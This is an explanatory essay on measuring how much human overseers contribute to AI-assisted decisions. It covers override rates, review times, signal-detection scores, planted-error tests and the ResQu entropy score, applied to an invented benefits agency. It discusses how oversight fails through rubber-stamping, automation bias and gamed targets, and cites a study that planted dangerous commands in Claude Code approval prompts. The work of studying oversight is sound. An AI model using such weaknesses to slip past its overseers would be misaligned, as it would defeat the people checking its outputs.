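# Measuring How Much a Human Overseer Contributed to a Decision Made with AI

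## What is being measured, and an example for testing the methods

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer monitors, approves or corrects what an AI system proposes or does. In a typical case, the system recommends that an insurer refuse a claim, or marks a region of a scan as suspect, and an overseer with the authority to decide otherwise signs the result. Laws in the European Union and elsewhere rely on the overseer as a safeguard, and courts and employers expect the overseer to explain decisions that turn out badly. Both assume that the overseer contributed something to the decision. Researchers in engineering, computer science, philosophy and law have proposed ways to measure how much, but these do not all measure the same quantity.

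A signature shows that a person was present, but it is harder to establish whether they judged anything, as a case from American health insurance illustrates. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported from internal documents and interviews with former employees that software at the insurer Cigna compared each diagnosis with a list of acceptable tests and procedures, and that doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system served to speed up payment. If the account is right, doctors signed all of these denials without using their medical judgement.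 The denials may still have been right. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. However, an outside reviewer reversed one refusal, of a $350 blood test, after the patient had pursued his appeal for months.

A controlled test gives firmer evidence about attention. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before running it, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are routine and safe, so users could approve that many even if they read each one carefully. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused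 it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the figures in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check. But even users who refused three times as often would still approve more than half of such commands. The habit seems specific to small, repeated approvals, since users reject 39% of the prompts in which Claude presents a whole plan.

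Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect such lapses with the conditions of the work. People who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention. They tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially when they see it before forming their own view. There is often too much material to review, and long reliance on automation weakens the skill reviewers need. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object on similar grounds to the phrase "human in the loop", which vendors and commentators can use to suggest safety without any evidence that the human has an effect.

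Several authors have set out what an overseer needs in order to affect a decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both permission and the practical ability to change the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives more formal conditions: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. All these conditions concern what a person is able and willing to do, so an overseer could meet every one of them and still have changed nothing in a given month.

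### Gates and switches

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe an overseer's position spatially. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the phrases causally instead. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if no run of the decision process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if every default run (one in which nobody outside the process intervenes) produces a decision anyway, but the person could stop, change or override the result. On an influential scale of automation levels, the boundary between these roles is just one more step, from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux hold that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

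The labels describe a person's role in a particular process, so the same person can be a gate in one and a switch in another. A driver whose car needs confirmation before it changes lanes is a gate for lane changes. If the same car reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, the driver is a switch for routing.

When an overseer acting as a switch watches attentively, finds nothing wrong and leaves the system alone, Baum and Laux hold that the overseer makes no causal difference to that output, which would have been the same with nobody watching. They nonetheless regard watchful non-intervention as a large part of effective oversight. It certifies the output, and it means that the overseer would have prevented a defective one. A measure based only on changed outputs captures none of this. Where a sign-off is mandatory, the person is instead a gate, and every decision depends on their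 signature, however routine signing has become.

A gate is necessary for every output of a process, while a switch is necessary only for the outputs that an intervention has shaped. We can't infer from either role whether the person exercised judgement. On ProPublica's account, the Cigna doctors were gates for each of some 300,000 denials. Baum and Laux would not count someone who clicks "approve" without genuine judgement as an overseer. The plainer usage is more practical for measurement. Anyone whose task is to approve or correct is an overseer, and a rubber stamp is an overseer whose approval follows the AI's output whatever the case contains.

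### Four senses of responsibility

Saying that an overseer "was responsible" for a wrongful denial can mean four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means that the person was a cause of the outcome. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a post. Legal liability means that the person can be punished or made to pay compensation. In negligence, the branch of civil liability that the paper singles out for AI, a defendant is liable if they owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm lay within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility requires that the person caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.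 Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care and respect for others.

Liability and moral responsibility each require causal responsibility, but causal responsibility is not enough to establish either. In a single event, these kinds of responsibility can therefore be divided differently among the parties. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose role was to be the last safeguard, pleaded guilty to endangerment and alone carried criminal liability. Her conduct was one of several causes. Porter and colleagues accept that she had been negligent, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures, for which Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge.

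Researchers disagree about whether causal responsibility comes in degrees, which matters a good deal for measurement. Porter and colleagues treat it as all or nothing, to avoid disputes about which cause is most important. They suggest counting a person as a cause if the person's conduct was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By this test, a clerk who signs 1,000 decisions unread is a cause of all 1,000. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) instead treats responsibility as a matter of degree, "the actual human contribution to system outcomes". An overseer may hold every duty and contribute very little because she lacks the authority to act, because the system is too opaque for her to use the authority she has, or because chance events in the system or its surroundings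 outweigh whatever she does. Most of the quantitative methods are meant to measure this graded contribution.

### Four questions about a contribution

Asking how much an overseer contributed may mean asking whether she made a difference, added information, improved the result, or was at fault, and the answers can differ.

Whether an overseer made a difference to a decision depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. If the baseline is the same process without the gate, no decision would be issued, so every gate makes a difference in every case, even one who approves everything. If the baseline is the AI acting alone, a gate who approves everything makes no difference. The direction of the change doesn't matter here, so an overseer who turns a right answer into a wrong one makes as much difference as one who does the reverse.

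Information concerns where the decision came from. Douer and Meyer describe a person who learns of an event only through the system, has no independent source, and performs the action the system indicates. She carries out the action, but the system supplied the content of the decision. Baum and Laux offer a related test based on whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case could have, but a surgeon who perceives tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. An overseer with independent knowledge may also leave every decision unchanged if that knowledge happens to agree with the recommendation.

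Judging improvement requires a standard of correctness, such as which claims were in fact valid. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assess the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either party would alone. The third is hard to achieve, and Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. An overseer can therefore contribute her own information and change many decisions, but still make the result worse.

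Fault depends on whether the overseer's conduct met a duty. An overseer who checks carefully but is deceived by a good forgery is not at fault for approving the wrong decision. One who never opens a file breaches a duty to review it even if the AI made no mistake, although negligence law imposes no liability for a breach that harms nobody. Where there is harm, the claimant must still show that the breach caused it, so the question of difference returns as whether a proper review would have caught the error. Gaube and colleagues also warn about organisations that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. An overseer in that position may look at fault for failing to do something she could never have done.

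### Four overseers and their claims

The following example is invented. Its use is that every method can take the same four people as input.

A benefits agency receives 1,000 claims in a month. Under its rules, it should deny 500 and pay 500. An AI system recommends denying 500 and paying the other 500, and it is right about 850. Its 150 errors are 75 recommendations to deny valid claims and 75 to pay invalid ones. No decision takes effect until an overseer signs it, so the overseer is a gate. If recommendations took effect unless she objected, she would be a switch, and the figures would stay the same. The reader knows the right decision on every claim, which a real agency seldom would.

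Ann, Ben and Cara each handle this batch. Without the AI, each would decide 800 claims correctly, 50 fewer than the AI does alone.

Ann approves everything, so 850 of her decisions are correct. Ben picks 50 recommended denials and 50 recommended payments at random and overrides them. The AI is wrong in 15% of each, so on average he corrects 15 errors and introduces 85, which leaves 850 + 15 − 85 = 780 correct decisions. Cara also overrides 50 of each, but the AI was wrong in 40 of the denials and 40 of the payments she chose. She corrects 80 errors and introduces 20, which leaves 850 + 80 − 20 = 910 correct decisions.

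Dan works in a different month, on another 1,000 claims, half of which the agency should again deny. He checks every file carefully and overrides the AI only when it is wrong. The AI makes no errors that month, so Dan overrides nothing, and all 1,000 decisions are correct.

| Overseer | Way of working | Overrides | AI errors among the overrides | Correct, AI alone | Correct, with the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
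| Ann | Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| Ben | Overrides at random | 100 | 15 on average | 850 | 780 on average |
| Cara | Overrides selectively | 100 | 80 | 850 | 910 |
| Dan | Checks all, overrides only errors | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ann gets 50 more claims right by signing whatever the AI recommends than she would by deciding alone, so an agency interested only in accuracy would prefer that she not review claims herself. The 75 people whose valid claims she denied will see it differently, since nobody looked at their files. It is uncertain whether a review by Ann would have helped any particular one of them, because she gets a fifth of cases wrong when she works without the AI.

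Ben and Cara have the same number of overrides, divided in the same way between denials and payments, so we need the right answers to tell them apart. Even the right answers may not be enough to distinguish Ann from Dan. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, both have causal power, because the agency would have accepted an override from either. Dan also has knowledge of the cases, which Ann lacks because she reads nothing. They differ in what they would do with a wrong recommendation. Ann received 150 of them and signed them all, but Dan received none. If Ann had worked in Dan's month, she would have made the same decisions he did.

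## Counting overrides, review time and caught errors

An organisation that employs overseers usually has some evidence about their work already. Its software can log each recommendation, each final decision and the time between them. A manager can use this log alone to work out how often an overseer disagrees with the AI and how long she takes. The manager also needs the correct answers, at least for a sample of cases, to find out whether the overseer was right to disagree.

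### The override rate

An overseer's override rate is the number of recommendations she overrode divided by the number she handled. Ann and Dan both have a rate of 0%, and Ben and Cara both have 10%. The rate can't distinguish someone who reads nothing from someone who checks every file, or random overrides from skilled ones. In real courts, skilled and unskilled judges also override at similar rates.

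The override rate also depends on what counts as one decision. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject plans far more often than individual commands. A user who has already corrected the plan may have little reason to stop the commands that follow from it. A low override rate for commands could therefore mean that users have stopped reading them or that they did their checking earlier.

### Override practice in public services

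In public services, how much we can learn from an override rate often depends on the rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a member of staff interviewed the person at a computer, the program scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total fixed the profile. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change anyone's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the unemployed could not appeal, and that the third profile shut people out of most active employment programmes.

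Many staff left the decision to the program, others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the person they were assessing wanted. In an official evaluation that GISWatch cites, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their daily work. Someone who thinks a tool useless may still leave its output alone if changing it is difficult, so a low override rate in these offices could have reflected the rules as well as the staff's views. The rate would also have missed some of the staff's influence, because they chose the answers that the program scored and could shape a profile before there was any recommendation to override.

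Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer completes a form of 35 indicators, and a formula returns one of five risk levels. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, explains that officers may raise the level if they know of something the form leaves out. An officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it, so she will appear in the log as agreeing. Since 2019, a second formula, for the risk of homicide, has also raised some levels automatically. Anyone counting officers' overrides would have to exclude these automatic increases.

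Catalan prisons have used another Spanish tool, RisCanvi, since 2009 to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend violently. According to the Eticas Foundation, staff seem to accept its result by default in most cases. That would matter most for prisoners rated as high risk, because Martínez Garay finds that many of them do not reoffend, although RisCanvi identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well. Prosecutors nonetheless tend to give high and medium ratings great weight.

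Officials who defer in this way aren't necessarily inattentive. Martínez Cristóbal attributes their deference partly to defensive pressures within the civil service, based on a qualitative study of legal, technical and institutional documents. An official who departs from a risk score and turns out to be wrong has to explain herself, while one who followed the score can point to it. Such documents can explain why officials defer, but they can't establish how often. Research on newer systems also lacks measurements of oversight. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models and found no shared metrics. The technical studies measured errors and bias in the models, while the governance studies measured neither oversight nor redress.

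### Review time

The median review time is the time that half of an overseer's reviews fall below. It is usually a better summary than the mean, because one file left open over lunch can raise the mean for a whole day. The 1.2 seconds per denial that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors is a mean, but it is low enough to be informative anyway. Across 300,000 denials in two months, it comes to about 100 hours of work, and at most one denial in 50 can have taken a full minute, even if the others took no time.

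A very short review time rules out reading the file. A log normally records how long a file was open on the screen, so a long time doesn't establish that anyone read it. Ann could match Dan's times by opening each claim and not reading it. An experienced reviewer may also settle a simple claim in seconds, so it is more useful to compare an overseer with herself than with a fixed minimum. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and for times that do not rise when the work becomes more complex. They also propose recording whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes go up. Each pattern is a reason to look closer, since falling times might mean that the overseer has stopped thinking or that she has learned the job.

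### Correct and incorrect overrides

Once we know the right answers, we can split overrides into correct ones, which replace a wrong recommendation with the right decision, and incorrect ones, which do the reverse. This distinguishes Cara, who made 80 correct overrides out of 100, from Ben, who made 15. If every mistake is equally bad, an overseer improves on the AI when more than half of her overrides are correct.

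The break-even point moves when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the agency regards denying a valid claim as six times as bad as paying an invalid one. Reversing a recommended denial is then worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds one in seven. The AI is wrong in 15% of its denials, which is slightly more than that, so even Ben's random reversals of denials would do a little more good than harm. Ben would deserve no credit for this, because he has still judged nothing. The gain would arise because the AI denies claims too readily given how the agency weighs the two mistakes. His reversals of recommended payments would do far more damage than before.

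The European Union's data protection supervisor defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm or improving decisions (EDPS, 2025). Cara meets this definition, but Ben doesn't. Dan doesn't meet it either, at least for the month in question, because he had nothing to improve.

In real cases, the right answers may be hard to get. Martínez Garay reports a 2016 study that followed 407 VioGén cases for three months. The tool had found no appreciable risk in 211 of them, and in three of those the woman reported new violence. An officer who raised the risk level in some of the 211 cases at random would have been right about one time in 70. A perceptive officer would do better, but her record might not show it, because if she raises a woman's risk level and the police then protect the woman successfully, no new violence occurs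 and the override looks like a mistake. The study also counted only violence that the women reported.

The split also leaves out the errors an overseer lets through, such as the 70 that Cara missed. Someone who overrode a single glaring error and signed everything else without reading it would have a perfect record of correct overrides.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for rejecting

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how people tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence is uncertain, such as scans with and without disease. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, who must tell the AI's errors from its correct recommendations. The hit rate is the share of the errors that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the correct recommendations that she rejects. Cara's hit rate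 is 80 out of 150, or 53%, and her false-alarm rate is 20 out of 850, or 2.4%. Ben's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 10%.

The theory explains these two rates by two properties of the overseer. Suppose that each file leaves her with an impression of how wrong the recommendation looks, and that we can place this impression on a scale. For correct recommendations, the impressions form a bell curve around a low value. For errors, they form a bell curve of the same width around a higher value. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′. She rejects a recommendation when the impression exceeds her response threshold. The quantity c, which researchers call response bias, is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for someone who needs strong evidence before she rejects anything. The formulas are:

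d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

| Overseer | Override rate | Correct overrides | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0% | None made | 0 of 150 | 0 of 850 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ben | 10% | 15 of 100 | 15 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 0 | 1.28 |
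| Cara | 10% | 80 of 100 | 80 of 150 | 20 of 850 | 2.07 | 0.95 |
| Dan | 0% | None made | No errors to catch | 0 of 1,000 | Undefined | Undefined |

Ben's sensitivity is zero because he is as likely to reject a correct recommendation as a wrong one. It would still be zero if he overrode recommendations twice as often or half as often.

Accuracy alone mixes sensitivity with response bias, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so two overseers with the same sensitivity can differ widely in accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its terms with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, which give a d′ of 2.12, almost the same as Cara's. At the benefits agency, an overseer with these rates would catch nearly all of the 150 errors but overturn 493 correct recommendations, and would finish with about 505 correct decisions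 to Cara's 910. This overseer can tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well as Cara can, but she rejects them on much weaker evidence. The agency could help her by persuading her to raise her threshold, whereas the same advice would only make Ben override less often.

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on both the AI and the overseer. It equals the AI's error rate times the hit rate, plus the share of correct recommendations times the false-alarm rate. For Cara this is 0.15 × 0.533 + 0.85 × 0.024, or 10%. If her rate fell to 5% next year, the AI might have improved, she might have become worse at spotting errors, or she might have grown more reluctant to reject. Even with a hit rate, we may be unable to tell the last two explanations apart. Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command less often late in a session than early on. They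 may have become worse at recognising danger, or readier to approve anything. We would need their false-alarm rates at both stages to find out.

Such scores can mislead readers because researchers define a hit differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, and it calculates both rates only from cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. A high hit rate in that study is a sign of willingness to defer to the AI, whereas in Cara's case it is a sign of willingness to reject the AI's advice.

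When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. A common fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases behind that rate. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) does this for people sorting hazardous images from safe ones. The fix gives Ann a hit rate of 0.5/150, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/850 and a d′ of 0.53. She reads nothing, but she appears to have some ability to detect errors because she received fewer errors than correct recommendations. Reports of d′ for an overseer who almost never overrides should therefore include the raw counts. The fix doesn't work for Dan because he received no errors, so n is zero.

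Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the method from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. The tester must first choose a standard of fairness, because an output that is unfair by one standard may be acceptable by another, and the hit rate changes with the choice. They also describe how features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. Experiments support this. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people checked information that an AI had extracted, and their success in catching errors changed with what they had learned beforehand and how the screen presented the material. Cara's d′ of 2.07 therefore describes her performance with a particular screen and particular files, and a new layout might change it.

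### Planted errors

To measure Dan's hit rate, someone has to give him recommendations known to be wrong. In a planted-error test, the tester mixes these with ordinary recommendations and counts how many the overseer rejects. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted items canaries, and suggest that an employer respond to missed ones by giving the overseer a break, a different task or retraining.

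Suppose the agency adds 20 fictitious claims with wrong recommendations to Dan's month, gives the same month's work to Ann, and withdraws the fictitious claims before any decision takes effect. Ann signs all 20, while Dan, who reads every file, rejects them. Their decisions on the 1,000 real claims are still identical, so no measure based on those decisions could distinguish them. The test provides evidence of what each would have done with a real error, which is the part of oversight that Baum and Laux see in watchful non-intervention. Even a small test can expose a rubber stamp. If Ann misses 20 errors in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence that her hit rate for errors of this kind is below 14%. After only five misses, the rate could still be as high as 45%.

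An overseer can still reject a faulty recommendation by luck, particularly if they reject a great many. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also records whether the overseer named the criterion that the recommendation violated, which it calls a right-reason hit. Ben would catch two of the 20 planted errors on average, but he would have trouble saying what was wrong with them.

The result also depends on which error the tester plants. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that already carried a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. To make the error realistic, they consulted teachers and other specialists and compared it with ChatGPT's grading mistakes. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in another. Each of the five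 answers was already labelled correct or incorrect, so a teacher needed only to count the correct ones.

Teachers could partly correct an unfair mark, so Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between the final mark and the fair one. Counting overrides would have treated a change from 5 to 6 the same as a change from 5 to 8. When the original mark was too harsh, leaving it alone would have meant a distance of 3 points. The average distance was 1.39 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Their regression estimates that the algorithm label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. An agency that tested overseers only by planting wrongful payments might therefore overrate those who let wrongful denials stand.

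Planted errors can also test whether overseers notice that a whole system has begun to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them in their final year of medical school, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block every correct answer was an override, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% was also their hit rate. They accepted the other 42% of the errors, even though the sound and the picture on the screen in that block came from different recordings.

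Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided accuracy had stayed steady, above 52%, so some of them must have changed right answers to wrong ones. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked. Most had overridden the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was failing. The AI's decline was much steeper than a hospital would normally see, and the task left out everything else a physician knows about a patient, so the exact rates may not apply in a clinic.

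Planting errors outside a laboratory makes overseers spend time on fictitious cases, and they may resent the deception or learn to recognise the fake files. Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. The agency would learn little about whether Dan can spot a misapplied rule from his perfect score on 20 forged payslips.

### Checklists or tests under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe ways to check compliance, ranging from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor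 the system for a set period while the tester recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when they should, and overrode accurately. A tester could also run an experiment to compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's output.

Ann could pass the checklist, since she may have attended the course on automation bias and know where the button is. Such an audit is cheap and repeatable, but Langer and colleagues acknowledge that it may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. They also doubt that anyone could write a complete checklist, since it could also cover the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and much else.

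An empirical test would catch Ann, but it needs people trained in experimental methods, and often several studies before the answer is reliable. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and it is unclear whether the test must be repeated after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest that the auditor begin with a checklist and turn to a test if the results are not clear enough. But a checklist can give a very clear result, with every box ticked, even when the overseer is a rubber stamp. A small planted-error test for everyone, followed by a fuller study where it finds problems, would work better, though it would cost more than paperwork.

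Both approaches still need a standard. For an output that may be unfair, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. The Act also sets no minimum hit rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could later justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. Small firms without a compliance department might hesitate to use AI at all.

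### Meeting a target without judgement

An overseer can meet a minimum override rate, which an agency might set to prevent rubber stamping, without reading any recommendations. If the minimum is 10%, Ann can comply by reversing every tenth recommendation unread, as Ben does, and her correct decisions fall from 850 to 780 on average. The rule is even worse for Dan. In a month when the AI makes no errors, he can reach 10% only by getting 100 claims wrong.

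Ann could also protect herself from complaints by reversing only recommended denials, because claimants seldom appeal against a payment. If the software counts any edit as an override, she could change a word in the decision letter without changing the decision. She could meet a minimum review time just as easily by opening a file and waiting.

Mitchell and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They also warn that data collected to support overseers can end up being used for workplace surveillance or performance reviews. An overseer whose pay depends on a number has a strong incentive to produce it. Employers who reward the number of cases closed create the opposite incentive, to avoid overrides, because each one takes time. Mitchell and colleagues would remove these productivity targets and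 reward careful oversight instead.

Planted errors are harder to game than a quota, as long as overseers can't tell which cases are planted, because overseers can reliably reject wrong recommendations and approve right ones only by telling them apart. But the agency also has to count false alarms. An overseer who rejected all 1,000 of the AI's recommendations would catch every error, planted or real, and decide 850 claims wrongly.

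## Measuring what the AI's output leaves undecided

Hit rates and planted-error tests need someone who knows the right answers. The Responsibility Quantification model (ResQu), which Douer and Meyer developed at Tel Aviv University, can work without known answers. It compares the AI's outputs with the final decisions and measures how much uncertainty about the decisions remains once we know the outputs. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the human and use its share of the total uncertainty to measure the human's causal responsibility.

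### Entropy and the ResQu formula

The model measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a decision Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A decision that is equally likely to be a denial or a payment has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If 90% of decisions were denials, we could guess the next one fairly well, and the entropy would be 0.469 bits. If every decision were a denial, the entropy would be 0.

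Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once we know another variable, Y. To calculate it, we sort the decisions into groups by the value of Y, find the entropy within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its size. If Y is the AI's recommendation, one group contains the claims the AI recommended denying and the other contains the claims it recommended paying.

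The responsibility score is the ratio of the two quantities:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | AI variables) / H(Z)

The score ranges from 0, when the AI variables completely determine the decision, to 1, when the decision is independent of them. With a single AI variable, the score equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an older statistic that measures the share of uncertainty about one variable that knowing another removes.

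In Douer and Meyer's full model, the human and the machine may each acquire information, analyse it and select an action, and the system's design determines whose selection takes effect. They condition on the data the machine acquired, its analysis and the action it selected. For a simple system that gives a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person, they reduce these variables to the recommendation. We can then calculate the score from a two-column log of recommendations and decisions.

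### The scores of the four overseers

At the benefits agency, the AI recommends 500 denials and 500 payments. Ann signs them all, so every decision within each group is the same, and her conditional entropy and score are both 0. Dan's decisions also all match the recommendations, so he scores 0 too.

Ben reverses 50 of the 500 recommended denials and 50 of the 500 recommended payments. Within each group, 90% of his decisions match the recommendation, which gives a conditional entropy of 0.469 bits. His reversals balance, so he still denies 500 of the 1,000 claims, and H(Z) is 1 bit. His score is 0.469, or 47%. Cara's decisions have the same proportions, so she gets the same score.

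| Overseer | Override rate | H(Z) | H(Z given the recommendation) | ResQu score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 | 850 |
| Ben | 10% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.469 | 780 on average |
| Cara | 10% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.469 | 910 |
| Dan | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 | 1,000 |

An override rate of 10% gives a score of 47% because entropy rises steeply when overrides first appear. With overrides spread evenly over the two groups, a rate of 1% gives a score of 8%, a rate of 5% gives 29%, and a rate of 20% gives 72%. The score reaches 100% when the overseer reverses half of the recommendations, and falls at higher rates. An overseer who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the AI's output could predict all her decisions. The 47% is thus a share of uncertainty. It does not mean that Cara made 47% of the decisions or should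 bear 47% of the blame for a bad one.

The score also depends on which recommendations Ben overrides. If he reversed 100 recommended denials and no recommended payments, his override rate would still be 10%, but his score would be 37%.

Ben's score is the more serious problem. Douer and Meyer assume no internal noise in the combined system, so whatever the AI leaves undecided must come from the human. Ben's random choices do come from him, but nothing in the claims influenced them. If he ignored the AI and tossed a coin for every claim, he would score 1, the maximum, and get about half the claims wrong. The score counts noise as contribution, so, like the override rate, it doesn't distinguish Cara's judgement from Ben's guesses. Distinguishing them would require a further test against the right answers.

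Dan's score of 0 follows from the definition, since Douer and Meyer set out to measure the human's unique contribution. Dan forms his own view of every claim, but his view always agrees with the AI's, so the AI's output fully predicts his decisions. The score is a reasonable measure of what he added that month, but it would be a poor reason to replace him with Ann.

### A weapon system with two detectors

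Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that finds objects in an area and classifies each one as a target or something that merely resembles one. A human operator decides whether to attack. The operator and the classifier use different properties of the object, such as its visual appearance and electromagnetic signature. Each has its own sensitivity, d′, for telling targets from other objects. The operator knows how good the classifier is and chooses the action with the best expected result, given how bad it would be to attack the wrong object or miss a target.

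Such an operator needs two thresholds. She attacks on weaker evidence of her own when the classifier reports a target, because the object is then more likely to be one, and requires stronger evidence when it reports no target. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart these thresholds move, and the less often her own observation changes the decision. The thresholds and the two sensitivities determine how often she attacks after each report, and we can calculate the two entropies from these frequencies.

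Douer and Meyer prove that, under these assumptions, the operator's score falls steadily as the classifier's sensitivity rises, and rises steadily with her own. The score tends to 0 as the classifier becomes many times more sensitive than she is, and to 1 as it becomes many times less sensitive. In the first case, a rational operator almost always follows the nearly perfect classifier, so the conditional entropy shrinks towards 0. The total entropy does not, because some objects are still targets and others aren't.

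In their numerical example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The operator's score is below 20% once the classifier is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the classifier is less than a third as sensitive as she is, she is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally sensitive, her score is between 40% and 60% if both are accurate, and between 60% and 80% if both are poor, because a poor classifier gives her little reason to change her mind.

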